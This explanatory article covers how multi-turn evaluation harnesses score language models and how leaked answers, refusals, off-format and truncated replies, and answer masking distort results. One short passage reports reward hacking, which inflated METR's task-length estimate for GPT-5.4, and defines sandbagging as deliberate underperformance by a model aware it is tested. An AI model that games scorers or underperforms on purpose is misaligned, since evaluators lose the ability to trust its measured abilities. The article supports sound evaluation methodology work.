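# Leaked answers, refusals, off-format and over-long replies in multi-turn tests of language models: how evaluation harnesses handle them and what that does to scores

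## How a multi-turn test turns a conversation into a score

A multi-turn test measures what a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do over a whole conversation. In a single-turn test, the model answers one question and a program compares its reply with the correct answer. In a multi-turn test, the model talks with someone, such as a user who explains the task bit by bit or a teacher who comments on mistakes. A second language model usually plays that part because real people are slow and expensive. When the conversation ends, a program gives it a score, and the average of these scores over many conversations becomes the model's published score.

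The program that does this work is the evaluation harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the infrastructure that supplies instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. For a conversational test the parts are:

- a store of test items with their correct answers
- a template that turns an item into a prompt
- a loop that passes messages between the two speakers
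- an extractor that finds the final answer inside a reply
- a scorer
- a stopping rule
- the averaging at the end

Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness from the "agent harness", the software that lets a model use tools and act. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" alone to mean the agent harness, the layer of prompts, tools, memory and retries around the model. In practice the two overlap, since a retry rule can be part of either.

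Multi-turn tests come in several kinds. In feedback tests, a model that answers wrongly is told so and can try again. In tutoring tests, one speaker teaches the other. In tests with gradually revealed tasks, the model receives a problem one piece at a time. In dialogue games, two players pursue a goal under fixed rules for their messages, and some games are aborted when a player breaks the rules. In customer-service tests such as τ-bench, the model handles a retail or airline request from a simulated customer.

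### One episode, step by step

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, includes one about a boy named Jay who is making snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and reaches 60 in 5 hours.

Suppose this problem turns up in a feedback test like the one in *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The harness takes the item from its store, adds an instruction to finish with a number, and sends the prompt to the tested model, whose ability the score should describe. The tested model treats the melting rate as hourly, although it is per quarter of an hour. It subtracts 2 from 20, divides 60 by 18 and replies that Jay needs about 3.3 hours. The extractor takes "3.3" from the reply, and the scorer compares it with the stored answer, 5, and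 records a failure.

The partner model, which plays the teacher, then gets the problem, the failed reply and the correct answer, with an instruction to help without revealing the answer. It writes, "Look again at how often the snowballs melt." The harness appends this to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the tested model, which corrects the rate and arrives at 5. The scorer finds that this matches the correct answer, and the episode (one complete conversation about one item) ends. If the model had kept failing, Jiang and colleagues' harness would have stopped after ten rounds.

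The last step is the average. With *m* problems in the test, accuracy after *k* attempts is

Acc(k) = (number of problems solved by attempt k) / m

Jiang and colleagues point out that this figure can never fall as *k* grows, because a solved problem stays solved. If a model solves 40 of 100 problems at the first attempt and 25 more by the tenth, 40% and 65% are both correct scores for the same conversations. The denominator is *m*, and somebody has to decide whether it includes episodes that did not run as intended.

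*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits the same problem into five pieces. The first is only the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The simulated user reveals the production rate, the target of 60 and the melting in later messages, at most one piece per turn. The harness classifies each reply as an answer attempt or another kind of turn, and scores only the attempts. The episode ends at the first correct answer or when the simulated user has nothing left to reveal.

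### Measurement artifacts

A measurement artifact is a difference in scores caused by how people run or score a test, not by the ability the test is meant to measure. Similarly, preparing a microscope slide can create structures that were not in the sample. The matching concept in psychology is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing under study. The paper reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and advises designers to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". In 21.1% of those benchmarks, the model must answer in a specific format, which can itself be difficult.

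The clearest way to expose a scoring artifact is to score the same replies under different rules. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) did this for multiple-choice benchmarks that combine images and text. It changed the fallback, the rule for scoring replies with no extractable answer, and accuracy moved by up to 22 percentage points. The gap was zero for three models that answered with a clean letter, so the size of the artifact depended on how much a model's replies rambled. The paper did not test conversations, which have at least four places where scoring rules can have a similar effect.

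The partner's message can give away the answer, which is called answer leakage. Suppose the teacher writes, "Not quite, he gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. Try again." The tested model copies the 5, and the harness records a success. To guard against this, Jiang and colleagues mask the final answer when a text pattern detects it. But masking the 5 still leaves "he gains 12 an hour", so the model only has to do one division. Whether that counts as a hint or a leak depends on how the test defines leakage.

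A refusal can be the right reply. After the first of Laban and Hayashi's five pieces, a model might reply, "I can't say how long Jay needs, because I don't have enough information." A harness that marks every turn without an answer as wrong would mark this reply wrong too. Other refusals come from safety training, and these make the score depend on willingness as well as ability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models and concluded that a low manipulation score may reflect stronger safeguards rather than weaker persuasive ability.

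A model can also give the correct answer in a form the extractor misreads. If the reply is "After five hours he has his 60 snowballs," an extractor that takes the last number returns 60 instead of 5, and the model fails a problem it solved. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) records a similar real case from GSM8K, in a problem about baking a cake. The stored answer is "2", and the grading rejected a model's "2:00pm", even though the worked solution behind the stored answer also reaches 2:00 pm.

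Finally, a reply can be so long that it reaches the limit on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and is cut off, which is called truncation. For example, a model might write "After 15 minutes he has 3, after 30 minutes 6, after 45 minutes 9, after" and be cut off at the fourth step. Its method is slow but sound, and would have reached 60 at the twentieth step. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a study of systems that send each question to one of several models, lists truncation and format mismatch as separate artifacts. Truncated replies got artificially low marks from the judge, a model that grades other models' text, and often contained no readable answer letter either. Questions therefore looked unsolvable when the models had only run out of tokens.

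Leaked answers raise a model's score, while refusals, off-format replies and over-long replies mostly lower it. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, because models differ in how often they refuse or write too much.

### Why several turns make matters worse

In a single-turn test, a grading mistake affects only one item, but in a conversation it also affects the turns that follow. If the tested model correctly answers 5 but the extractor reads 60, the harness marks the answer wrong and prompts the partner for feedback on it. Every later turn is then about an error the model didn't make. The partner may find fault with the correct solution, and the model may then abandon it.

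The tested model's own early mistakes carry forward too. Laban and Hayashi sorted their programming and mathematics conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models did better in the last group than in the first. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to early attempts containing guesses about details the user has not yet given, which then clash with what the user reveals later. This is plausible, but they sorted conversations after the fact rather than making models wait, so part of the gap may come from which problems models tend to answer early.

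A second model also introduces errors. Laban and Hayashi checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that the simulated user revealed exactly one piece in 96% of its turns, and that the extractor worked on 97% of answer attempts. Later turns repaired some of these errors, and about 98% of the conversations remained valid. That is good enough for the large effects they report, but their simulated user only has to choose and rephrase lines from a prepared list. A partner that writes its own feedback can go wrong in more ways. Jiang and colleagues found cases where the feedback missed the real mistake or introduced a new one, even though the partner had the correct answer. Judge models can also fail in a less expected way, by declining to give a rating. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none on identical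 prompts.

Stopping at the first correct answer also gives the model extra attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With *p* at 30%, that gives 83% after five tries and 97% after ten, even if the model learns nothing. Real retries are not independent. On multiple-choice questions, where a model could work through the options, Jiang and colleagues found that models tended to stick to one or two wrong choices. Still, a rise in score from the first attempt to the tenth reflects both the use of feedback and the luck of repeated tries. A better baseline is their condition in which the partner says only that the answer is wrong. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points above that baseline. Both conditions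 allow the same number of attempts, so retries alone cannot account for the difference, though a leaked answer could.

When a task is revealed gradually, the model gets extra attempts, which can raise its multi-turn score. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), the later conference version of the snowball study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues allow up to five attempts at a task split into five pieces and count the best one. The single-turn version allows one attempt. Scores still fell by 39% on average when the task came in pieces, so the extra attempts, if anything, make the reported drop too small. A follow-up tested models from GPT-5 onward and found losses of up to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

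### OpenAI's list of threats to a valid result

OpenAI's page from May 2026 addresses third-party evaluations, in which outside organisations test a company's models. It names five things that can spoil a result:

- Reward hacking, where a system earns credit through a shortcut in the task or the scorer. The evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6.
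- Refusals that hide the behaviour under test.
- Contamination, where the tasks or answers were in the training data or the model could find them during the test, for instance by browsing.
- Broken problems, which include unfair scoring, ambiguous wording and tasks that nobody could solve.
- Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that shows awareness of the evaluation.

The snowball problem is itself slightly flawed, because a model that carefully works out the timing of the melting is marked wrong. If the melting happens at the end of each quarter of an hour, Jay has 57 snowballs after 4 hours and 45 minutes, makes three more in the next nine minutes, and reaches 60 at 4 hours and 54 minutes.

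Of the four problems, OpenAI's list names only refusals. OpenAI asks evaluators to report whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised. An answer leaked by the conversation partner resembles contamination, except that it comes from the test's second speaker. Marking an off-format reply wrong would fall under unfair scoring. Truncation falls under OpenAI's point about budgets, which is that a score does not measure a capability if the harness or the budget prevents the system from using it. In one set of cyber-security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

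Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, conclude more generally that a score depends on both the model and the harness, because the harness controls parsing, retrying and stopping. Their evidence comes from long tasks with tools. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another. The two harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they manage context, so it is unclear how much of the 9.5-point gap, if any, comes from how they treat replies that do not fit the scoring rule.

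## What counts as a leaked answer, and how leaks are detected

An answer leaks when the model that is supposed to find it receives the correct answer, or enough of it to make the remaining work trivial. The hardest part of applying this definition is deciding what counts as trivial, because every useful hint makes the remaining work easier.

### Degrees of leakage

In the snowball problem, Jay makes 20 an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes and wants 60. A teacher could leak the answer, 5 hours, to a different degree with each of these messages:

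| Degree | Teacher's message | Work left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer verbatim | "He needs 5 hours." | Copying |
| An equivalent form | "He needs 300 minutes." | Converting a unit |
| A key intermediate result | "He gains 12 an hour." | One division |
| A hint that leaves only trivial work | "It's a whole number between 4 and 6." | Naming the only number left |
| A worked solution with other numbers | "Mia makes 40 an hour and 3 melt every 10 minutes. That is 18 an hour, so she gains 22 and has 66 after 3 hours." | Repeating the steps |

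Nearly everyone would call "5 hours" and "300 minutes" leaks. "He gains 12 an hour" is less clear-cut. It leaves a division to do, but the teacher has already done the hard part, which is noticing that the melting rate is per quarter of an hour. The range leaves no mathematics to do, although it doesn't state the answer. Mia's problem shares no numbers with Jay's, but a model that copies its method will get Jay's answer.

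Legitimate help also comes in degrees. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help. From lowest to highest, they are encouragement, restating the problem, pointing to a concept, asking a leading question about the next step, describing the approach in words, working through a different problem, giving partial pseudocode and showing the full solution. Before each reply, a program sets the highest level allowed on that turn, mainly from the student's record, and weaker students generally get a higher limit. On this approach, a message is a leak if it exceeds the limit set beforehand. Test designers would also benefit from setting such a limit.

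Leakage also differs from training-data contamination, which leaves no reliable trace in the conversation. A leak is in a message that anyone can read afterwards. Writing new, unpublished problems guards against contamination, but a teacher can still reveal the answers.

A leak's effect on the score depends on which speaker is being tested. A leak helps a model that receives feedback, but in a tutoring test the tested model is usually the tutor, and a leak counts against it. The leak rate is then what the test measures, not an artifact, but the harness still has to define and detect leaks.

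### A written criterion and some borderline cases

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage in unusual detail. The benchmark checks whether AI tutors teach students differently depending on gender, immigration background, first language or family income, and leakage is one of five labels for each tutor message. A tutor leaks if it gives away the final answer, even partly, or an important intermediate step that was left for the student to work out. Equivalent forms count, so if the question is 2 × 12, both "24" and "20 + 4" are leaks. In physics, a tutor leaks by explaining how wind and gravity move a sand dune before the student has reasoned it through. In chemistry, a tutor leaks by writing out the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, with the reason for it.

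Human annotators decide each case with three questions:

1. Has the student already stated this content? If so, it is not a leak.
2. Did the tutor reveal a result, value, concept or reasoning link that the student should reach independently? If so, it is a leak.
3. Did the tutor only ask a question, hint at a direction or narrow the scope without giving content? If so, it is not a leak.

If a student says "5 hours" and the tutor replies "Yes, 5 hours," the procedure's first question rules out a leak because the student has already stated the answer. That is sensible, since the student did the work. But if the student writes "Is it 4, 5 or 6?" and the tutor replies "Yes, 5," the procedure still finds no leak, even though the tutor picked out the answer. The procedure has no exception for guessing, which matters most on multiple-choice questions, where a student can list the options.

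In one of the benchmark's dialogues, a confirmation turns into a leak. The question is about a phase of water with properties between those of a gas and a liquid. The student guesses "superfluid", then "supercritical". The tutor replies that the name is "supercritical fluid" and adds that it relates to passing a critical point. The human label and the automatic judge's label both mark this as a leak. The student had produced the key word, but the tutor completed the term and explained it.

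Leading questions are harder to classify. "How many snowballs melt in a full hour?" directs the student to the exact conversion that went wrong, but it contains no result, so it is not a leak under the annotators' third question. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues gave their judge model a stricter prompt, which instructs it "when in doubt, choose 1", where 1 means a leak. The prompt counts as leaks hints that leave only one possible next thought, wording that exposes the operation, and worked examples with the same structure as the problem. A question is safe only if it has no subject content. The snowball question is probably a leak under that prompt, so the judge model and the annotators it stands in for use different definitions.

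The judge and the human annotators still agreed well. On 180 tutor messages, agreement on leakage was 0.93 among the three annotators and 0.87 between the judge and the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators had refined their criterion on those same conversations, so agreement may be lower on new ones. It may also be lower for tutors that rely on leading questions, where the two definitions differ most.

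### What pattern matching and judges miss

There are two main kinds of leak detector. The simpler one searches a message for the text of the answer. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and makes it easy to see why a message was flagged. But it only finds wordings its author anticipated. A search for the number 5 catches the first message in the table above and none of the other four. It would also miss "five hours" and would flag "5 more snowballs", which has nothing to do with the answer.

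The other kind is a judge, which reads the problem and the message and decides whether the message reveals the answer. A judge can recognise paraphrases and intermediate results, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) combines answer matching with a judge to test tutors that know the solution and face simulated students who press for it. On GSM8K problems, a digit match flags any message containing the final answer, and the judge then decides whether the message really leaks it. For multiple-choice questions, the filter checks for the correct letter or the text of the correct option. For programming tasks, the harness uses no judge. It runs the official tests on the tutor's code and counts a working solution as a leak. The judge's agreement with human annotators was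 0.81 for tutor messages and 0.88 for student messages, but each figure is based on only 30 examples.

The judge receives only what the filter flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a leak that contains no matching digits. The resulting leak rates therefore cover little beyond explicit final answers. Against the most persistent simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 34% of conversations and GPT-5 in 4.58%. Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 82%, Qwen2.5-32B in 70% and Qwen2.5-72B in 80%, so size alone did not help. In one conversation, GPT-5 indicated that the answer lay in a narrow range of whole numbers, such as between 9 and 11. Zhao, Knežević and Käser did not count this as a leak because the tutor never stated the answer, although 10 is the only number left if the range excludes its endpoints. GPT-5 was clearly more careful than the smaller models, but its rate would be higher under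 a broader definition.

A detector must also identify who gave the answer first. The same study counts leaks by the student separately, because simulated students often solved the problem themselves instead of extracting the answer. With a student that was only prompted to press for the answer, the Qwen2.5-32B tutor leaked in 4% of conversations, and the student reached the answer unaided or through hints in 75%. With a student trained for the role, the tutor leaked in 70% and the student reached the answer in 3%. The trained student pushed harder, which probably explains much of the change. But the harness ends the conversation as soon as either speaker gives the answer, so a tutor's low leak rate can also partly reflect a capable student who solved the problem quickly and left the tutor less time to leak it.

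Pattern matching misses some of the answers that programming tutors leak. Pisan uses a detector that looks for blocks of text resembling C++ code, and notes that by design it misses solutions split across code blocks, written in plain prose or written in another programming language. A tutor can also leak the answer without code by naming the exact bug, which leaves the student nothing to find. For instance, it might tell the student that a comparison should be "less than" instead of "less than or equal". A second model, which audited the replies, caught this.

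The auditing model also made mistakes. In the first test run, it classified only 54% of the tutor's replies as staying within the permitted level of help. Pisan sorted the rejections by cause and found that half were for unsupported citations. The auditor had not received the course materials that the tutor was citing, so it treated legitimate references as unfounded. The true figure was about 77%. These percentages are rough, because each run had about two dozen messages and one message shifts them by roughly four points, but a single misjudged message could not explain a 23-point gap.

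Judges can also respond to the form of a message and overlook its content. In the supercritical-fluid dialogue, the tutor asked whether the student could recall the reason for the name, then gave the reason in the next sentence. The judge correctly marked the leak but also credited the tutor with leaving the student something to work out. The human annotator did not give that credit.

### How accurate the detectors are

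Agreement figures don't reveal whether a detector misses leaks or raises false alarms. For that, a test needs precision, the share of flagged passages that really are leaks, and recall, the share of real leaks that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, report all three. Their experiment resembles a teacher handing over part of a solution, though it is not a conversation. They give a weaker model progressively longer excerpts of a strong model's written reasoning, starting with the first few per cent, and measure how often the weaker model reaches the correct answer. A high average should mean that the reasoning is easy to follow, but if an excerpt contains the answer, the weaker model can copy it.

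For MATH, a set of competition problems, leaked answers are detected with text patterns, such as the correct answer after "therefore" or in the box that conventionally marks a final answer. For GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LSAT (logic puzzles from law-school admission tests), a judge reads a sentence and decides which option, if any, it gives as the answer. Both detectors were checked against sentences labelled by hand.

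| Test | Detector | Sentences checked | Real leaks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Text patterns | 100 | 29 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Judge | 37 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LSAT | Judge | 68 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The text patterns rarely raised a false alarm but missed about a quarter of the leaks. About a third of the judge's flags were wrong. The GPQA figures rest on only seven leaks, so one more miss would have cut recall from 0.86 to 0.71. The tasks also differ, so the table doesn't establish that patterns beat judges in general. A harness that removes everything these detectors flag still leaves some inflated results in the data and discards some good ones.

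### Dropping the leaking cases and running the analysis again

Once a harness has found leaks, it can replace them with a placeholder such as "[masked]" or drop the affected cases. Repeating the analysis without those cases shows how much the results depended on them.

Roytburg and colleagues re-ranked 12 reasoning models after removing every excerpt that contained a detected answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 1st to 6th place on MATH, from 2nd to 9th on GPQA and from 1st to 4th on LSAT. Much of its apparent clarity came from stating the answer before the end. The other models moved by at most two places on MATH and LSAT, but on GPQA six of the 12 moved by three or more. Pooled over the three tests, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.81, where 1 would mean no change in order. This supports the overall ranking but is weak evidence for the order of any two particular models.

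Six of the 12 models scored higher on MATH after the removal. Removing copied answers cannot by itself make a weaker model more successful, so the filter probably distorted the new scores by changing the mix of cases. A solution that states its answer early loses most of its excerpts, while one in which the detector never finds the answer keeps all of them, including the last and most helpful. As a second check, Roytburg and colleagues used only the first half of each solution, where leaks are less common, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.93 with the original.

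In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 222 feedback messages for multiple-choice biology questions, which 321 high school students then used to revise their answers. The researchers told GPT-5 not to reveal the answer, and no message stated it outright. But when they read all the messages by hand, they found that 29 gave it away indirectly. For a question about matching causes with effects, for example, the feedback explained the pairs so fully that only one option fitted.

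The study compares a plain explanation, called Normal, with five variants:

- Keywords highlights important terms.
- Actionability adds revision steps and checklists.
- Novelty adds information from beyond the course.
- Coverage explains every element needed for the answer.
- Positivity adds praise.

With all messages included, students revised their answers correctly significantly less often after each of the five variants than after Normal. Without the leaking messages, this difference remained statistically significant for Actionability, Novelty and Positivity, but not for Keywords and Coverage. Normal was still the most effective, though its rate of correct revisions fell from 65.7% to 64.2%. The students' ratings of the feedback barely changed.

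The two effects were lost for different reasons. For Coverage, the estimated disadvantage hardly moved (from −0.519 to −0.466 in the regression), but the number of responses fell from 171 to 136, which made a difference of that size harder to distinguish from chance. For Keywords, the estimate roughly halved, from −0.530 to −0.254, because accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.2% when the leaks were removed, although removing leaked answers would be expected to lower it. The published counts imply that only about 19 of the 51 excluded Keywords revisions (37%) were correct. The leaks were concentrated in matching questions, and if those were harder than the rest, removing the leaks also made the remaining test easier.

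Furuhashi and colleagues use the version without leaks as their main analysis, reasoning that a revealed answer helps students for reasons unrelated to the feedback's design. But 18 of the 29 leaks came from Actionability and Coverage, where detailed guidance tends to narrow the options. A leak is arguably part of how feedback works in these designs, and excluding it removes part of the effect. They acknowledge that the exclusion could introduce selection bias but judge its practical impact to be small. They publish both versions, so readers can check this.

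### Leaks across sessions

All these detectors examine one message or one conversation at a time, so a learner can get around them by starting a new conversation. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, studied learners who ask for one step per session, or who ask for a full solution to a "practice" problem that is the assigned problem with different numbers. The second request produces the kind of message in the Mia example. A check for the assigned problem's answer or intermediate values would not detect it, because the message contains none of them.

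Their remedy is a ledger, a record for each learner of what the tutor has already revealed about each problem. A solver first breaks the problem into steps and notes the type of each. The snowball problem has four: a division (60 ÷ 15 = 4 melting periods an hour), a multiplication (2 × 4 = 8 melted), a subtraction (20 − 8 = 12 gained) and a division (60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours). The ledger then works out which steps the learner could now derive. If *D* is the set of results the tutor has revealed and *M* the set of step types it has demonstrated in worked solutions, the derivable set *C* is the smallest set for which

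C = D ∪ {steps whose type is in M and whose earlier steps are all in C}

The system blocks a reply if it would bring the final answer into *C*, or if *C* would then cover more than half of the steps the learner hasn't already demonstrated. If the tutor has revealed 8 and 12, that is exactly half of the four steps, so it is still allowed. If the tutor has also demonstrated division in a worked example, the final step becomes derivable and the system blocks the reply. Mia's solution demonstrates all three types of step, so the system would block it even if the tutor had revealed nothing else.

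Muttineni and colleagues compared the ledger with weaker checks on 60 arithmetic problems and two small tutor models. The figures are the share of attempts after which the learner held the final answer:

| Request and tutor | No check | Check on each reply | Check on each session | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbered problem, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Renumbered problem, Phi-3.5-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
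| One step per session, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One step per session, Phi-3.5-mini | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The per-session check made no difference on renumbered problems, while the ledger removed over 80% of the leaks. On requests for one step at a time, the ledger did no better than the per-session check. But in a simulation with longer problems and twelve sessions per learner, the ledger reduced leaks on these requests from 33.8% to 24.6%.

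The ledger depends on a model recognising when two problems have the same structure. In the main run, the model used for this matched 82% of the renumbered problems to their originals. When each tutor analysed the problems itself, the match rates were 72% and 57%, and the ledger's leak rates rose to 0.20 and 0.43. In the simulation, lowering the permitted share of derivable steps from a half to a quarter cut one-step-at-a-time leaks to 13.6%, but it also reduced the share of problems that weaker honest learners completed from 94.0% to 85.9%.

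The learners were scripts, and the ledger's rule assumes that anyone who has seen a type of step can carry it out. That is reasonable for a capable language model but less so for a struggling student, who may actually learn from a worked example. Pisan's tutor, for instance, allows worked examples of different problems at its sixth level of help. Most harnesses avoid leaks across sessions by starting each episode with an empty history. That doesn't protect a test of an assistant with long-term memory, and the risk is greater if many of the test's items come from the same template.

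## Masking the answer inside a message

When a harness replaces a leaked answer with a placeholder instead of dropping the episode, the item stays in the denominator and the model still gets the rest of the advice. But this edits the conversation, and the harness may remove too little or too much. This matters for the feedback study by Jiang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, because its main conclusion depends on what the model can still read after masking.

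### Ten attempts with a teacher who knows the answer

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how much of a good teacher's advice a model can use. As in the snowball example, the tested model, here called the solver, gets feedback on every failed attempt for up to ten rounds. The study puts the whole history into a single prompt each round, but splitting it into alternating turns made little difference. Accuracy can't fall from one round to the next, so a flat curve means further feedback is producing no new solutions.

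The study compares three kinds of feedback:

- Binary feedback contains only the information that the answer is wrong.
- For self-generated feedback, the solver receives the correct answer in a separate step, along with the worked solution if the task has one, and comments on its own failed attempt.
- For strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini writes the comments from the same information.

Of the nine tasks, AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are competition mathematics, TriviaQA and PopQA are factual questions, and MMLU and MMLU Pro are multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The others are GPQA and two artificial multiplication tasks, one with five-digit decimal numbers and one in hexadecimal (base 16). The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

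Strong-model feedback helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA. The gains over binary feedback, in percentage points, were:

| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 (8 problems) | 6.6 (13 questions) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 (10 problems) | 13.1 (26 questions) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 (8 problems) | 10.6 (21 questions) |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A gain of eight or ten problems is unlikely to be chance, but Scout leads the other two by only two problems, which could be.

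*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) found gaps of similar size on a different task. Four models translated ordinary-language requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how signals change over time. Feedback that identified the error beat a bare "incorrect, try again" by 9.6 to 26.5 points. Both conditions again allowed retries.

All five solvers that Jiang and colleagues tested still levelled off below target accuracy, the study's term for the score of an ideal model that uses all the feedback it gets. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The best models ended 15 to 25 points short of the target on AIME, or about five to seven problems, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. On hexadecimal multiplication, no model scored above 20%. Jiang and colleagues named this shortfall "feedback friction" and concluded that models resist feedback.

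### What the mask removes in each task

Two safeguards keep the answer from the solver. The teacher's prompt forbids it to reveal the correct answer or the content of the correct option. Text patterns then replace any answer that appears anyway with "[masked]". The patterns vary by task:

| Task | What the harness masks |
|---|---|
| MMLU, MMLU Pro, GPQA | The letter of the correct option in all its written forms, such as in brackets, in bold or in a box |
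| TriviaQA | Every listed alias of the answer |
| PopQA | Every entry in the list of possible answers |
| MATH-500 | The answer as a standalone number or in a box |
| Five-digit multiplication | The same, plus the partial products |
| Hexadecimal multiplication | Only the final sum |

The published rules don't mention AIME by name, but the general policy of replacing numerical answers presumably covers it.

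These masking rules can miss some answers. PopQA lists few alternative wordings for each answer, so Jiang and colleagues used a judge to give solvers credit for valid answers worded differently. But the mask still relies on the short list, so a teacher could use a wording that the judge would accept but the mask would miss. On MATH-500, some answers are expressions such as 2√3, which a pattern written for numbers might not catch in running text.

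On multiple-choice questions, the placeholder can give away the answer. Suppose the teacher writes, "Options A, C and D ignore friction, but B doesn't." The solver reads, "Options A, C and D ignore friction, but [masked] doesn't," and can name the missing letter. Masking all four letters would prevent this, but then the solver couldn't tell which options the teacher was criticising. The letter mask also doesn't cover the wording of the correct option, so the harness depends on the teacher following its instructions to keep that hidden.

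The two multiplication tasks get opposite treatment. For ordinary numbers, the feedback includes a template that splits 19365 × 12534 into (19000 + 365) × (12000 + 534) and lists the four smaller products. The mask hides all four results, since the solver would otherwise only have to add them up. (The paper's example gives the total as 242,579,910, but the products add up to 242,720,910. This is probably a slip in the illustration, because both Claude models ended with nearly perfect scores on this task.)

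For hexadecimal numbers, which are much harder for models, the mask hides only the last step. The template also lists running totals, so in the paper's example the solver only has to compute 30B86DD63 + 698370000.

### Under-masking and over-masking

Harnesses usually mask with regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that a program searches for in text. Suppose the teacher in the snowball problem forgets its instructions and writes:

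"You took off 2 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour. Divide 60 by 12 and you get five, so he needs 5 hours."

The stored answer is 5. Four increasingly thorough rules would change the message as follows:

| Rule | What the solver reads after "2 melt every" |
|---|---|
| Replace every 5 | "1[masked] minutes. He gains 12 an hour. Divide 60 by 12 and you get five, so he needs [masked] hours." |
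| Replace 5 only where it stands alone | "15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour. Divide 60 by 12 and you get five, so he needs [masked] hours." |
| Replace "five" as well | "15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour. Divide 60 by 12 and you get [masked], so he needs [masked] hours." |
| Replace the intermediate result 12 as well | "15 minutes. He gains [masked] an hour. Divide 60 by [masked] and you get [masked], so he needs [masked] hours." |

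Replacing every 5 damages the 15, which is the number the solver most needs to notice, and still leaves "five" in the text. The solver can look up the 15 in the question, but it couldn't recover a number that only the teacher had supplied. The regex `\b5\b` protects the 15 because the word-boundary markers (`\b`) require the 5 to stand alone. It would still turn 3.5 into "3.[masked]", because a decimal point counts as a boundary. Adding "five" to the pattern removes every direct statement of the answer but leaves "divide 60 by 12", from which the solver can calculate it.

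Only the last rule leaves the solver much to work out. It resembles the rule for ordinary multiplication, and it produces good feedback, which identifies the mistake and the method but not the numbers. The same rule would do harm if the mistake were different. If the solver had correctly found 12 and then miscalculated 60 ÷ 12 as 6, the comment "60 divided by 12 is not 6" would become "60 divided by [masked] is not 6", and the solver could no longer tell that its 12 was right.

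Under-masking leaves the answer in the message, or enough information to make the remaining work trivial. Over-masking removes something other than the answer that the solver needed to correct its mistake. In the terms used for leak detectors, these are failures of recall and precision respectively, and the crudest snowball rule makes both errors in one message.

Under-masking raises scores with detailed feedback, so some of the 26.7-point gain on AIME could come from hints like "divide 60 by 12". Over-masking weakens the evidence that solvers resist feedback, because a solver may have failed for lack of information. Under-masking doesn't weaken that evidence, since a solver that fails despite such a hint is making even poorer use of its feedback.

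### From a plateau to resistance

The inference from a flat accuracy curve to "models resist feedback" needs five premises:

1. The teacher's feedback is correct and addresses the mistake.
2. After masking, the feedback still contains what the solver needs.
3. The solver has the knowledge and skill to carry out the correction.
4. The harness recognises a correct answer when the solver gives one.
5. After ten rounds, accuracy is still below the target.

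If all five hold, the solver had feedback it could have used and didn't use it.

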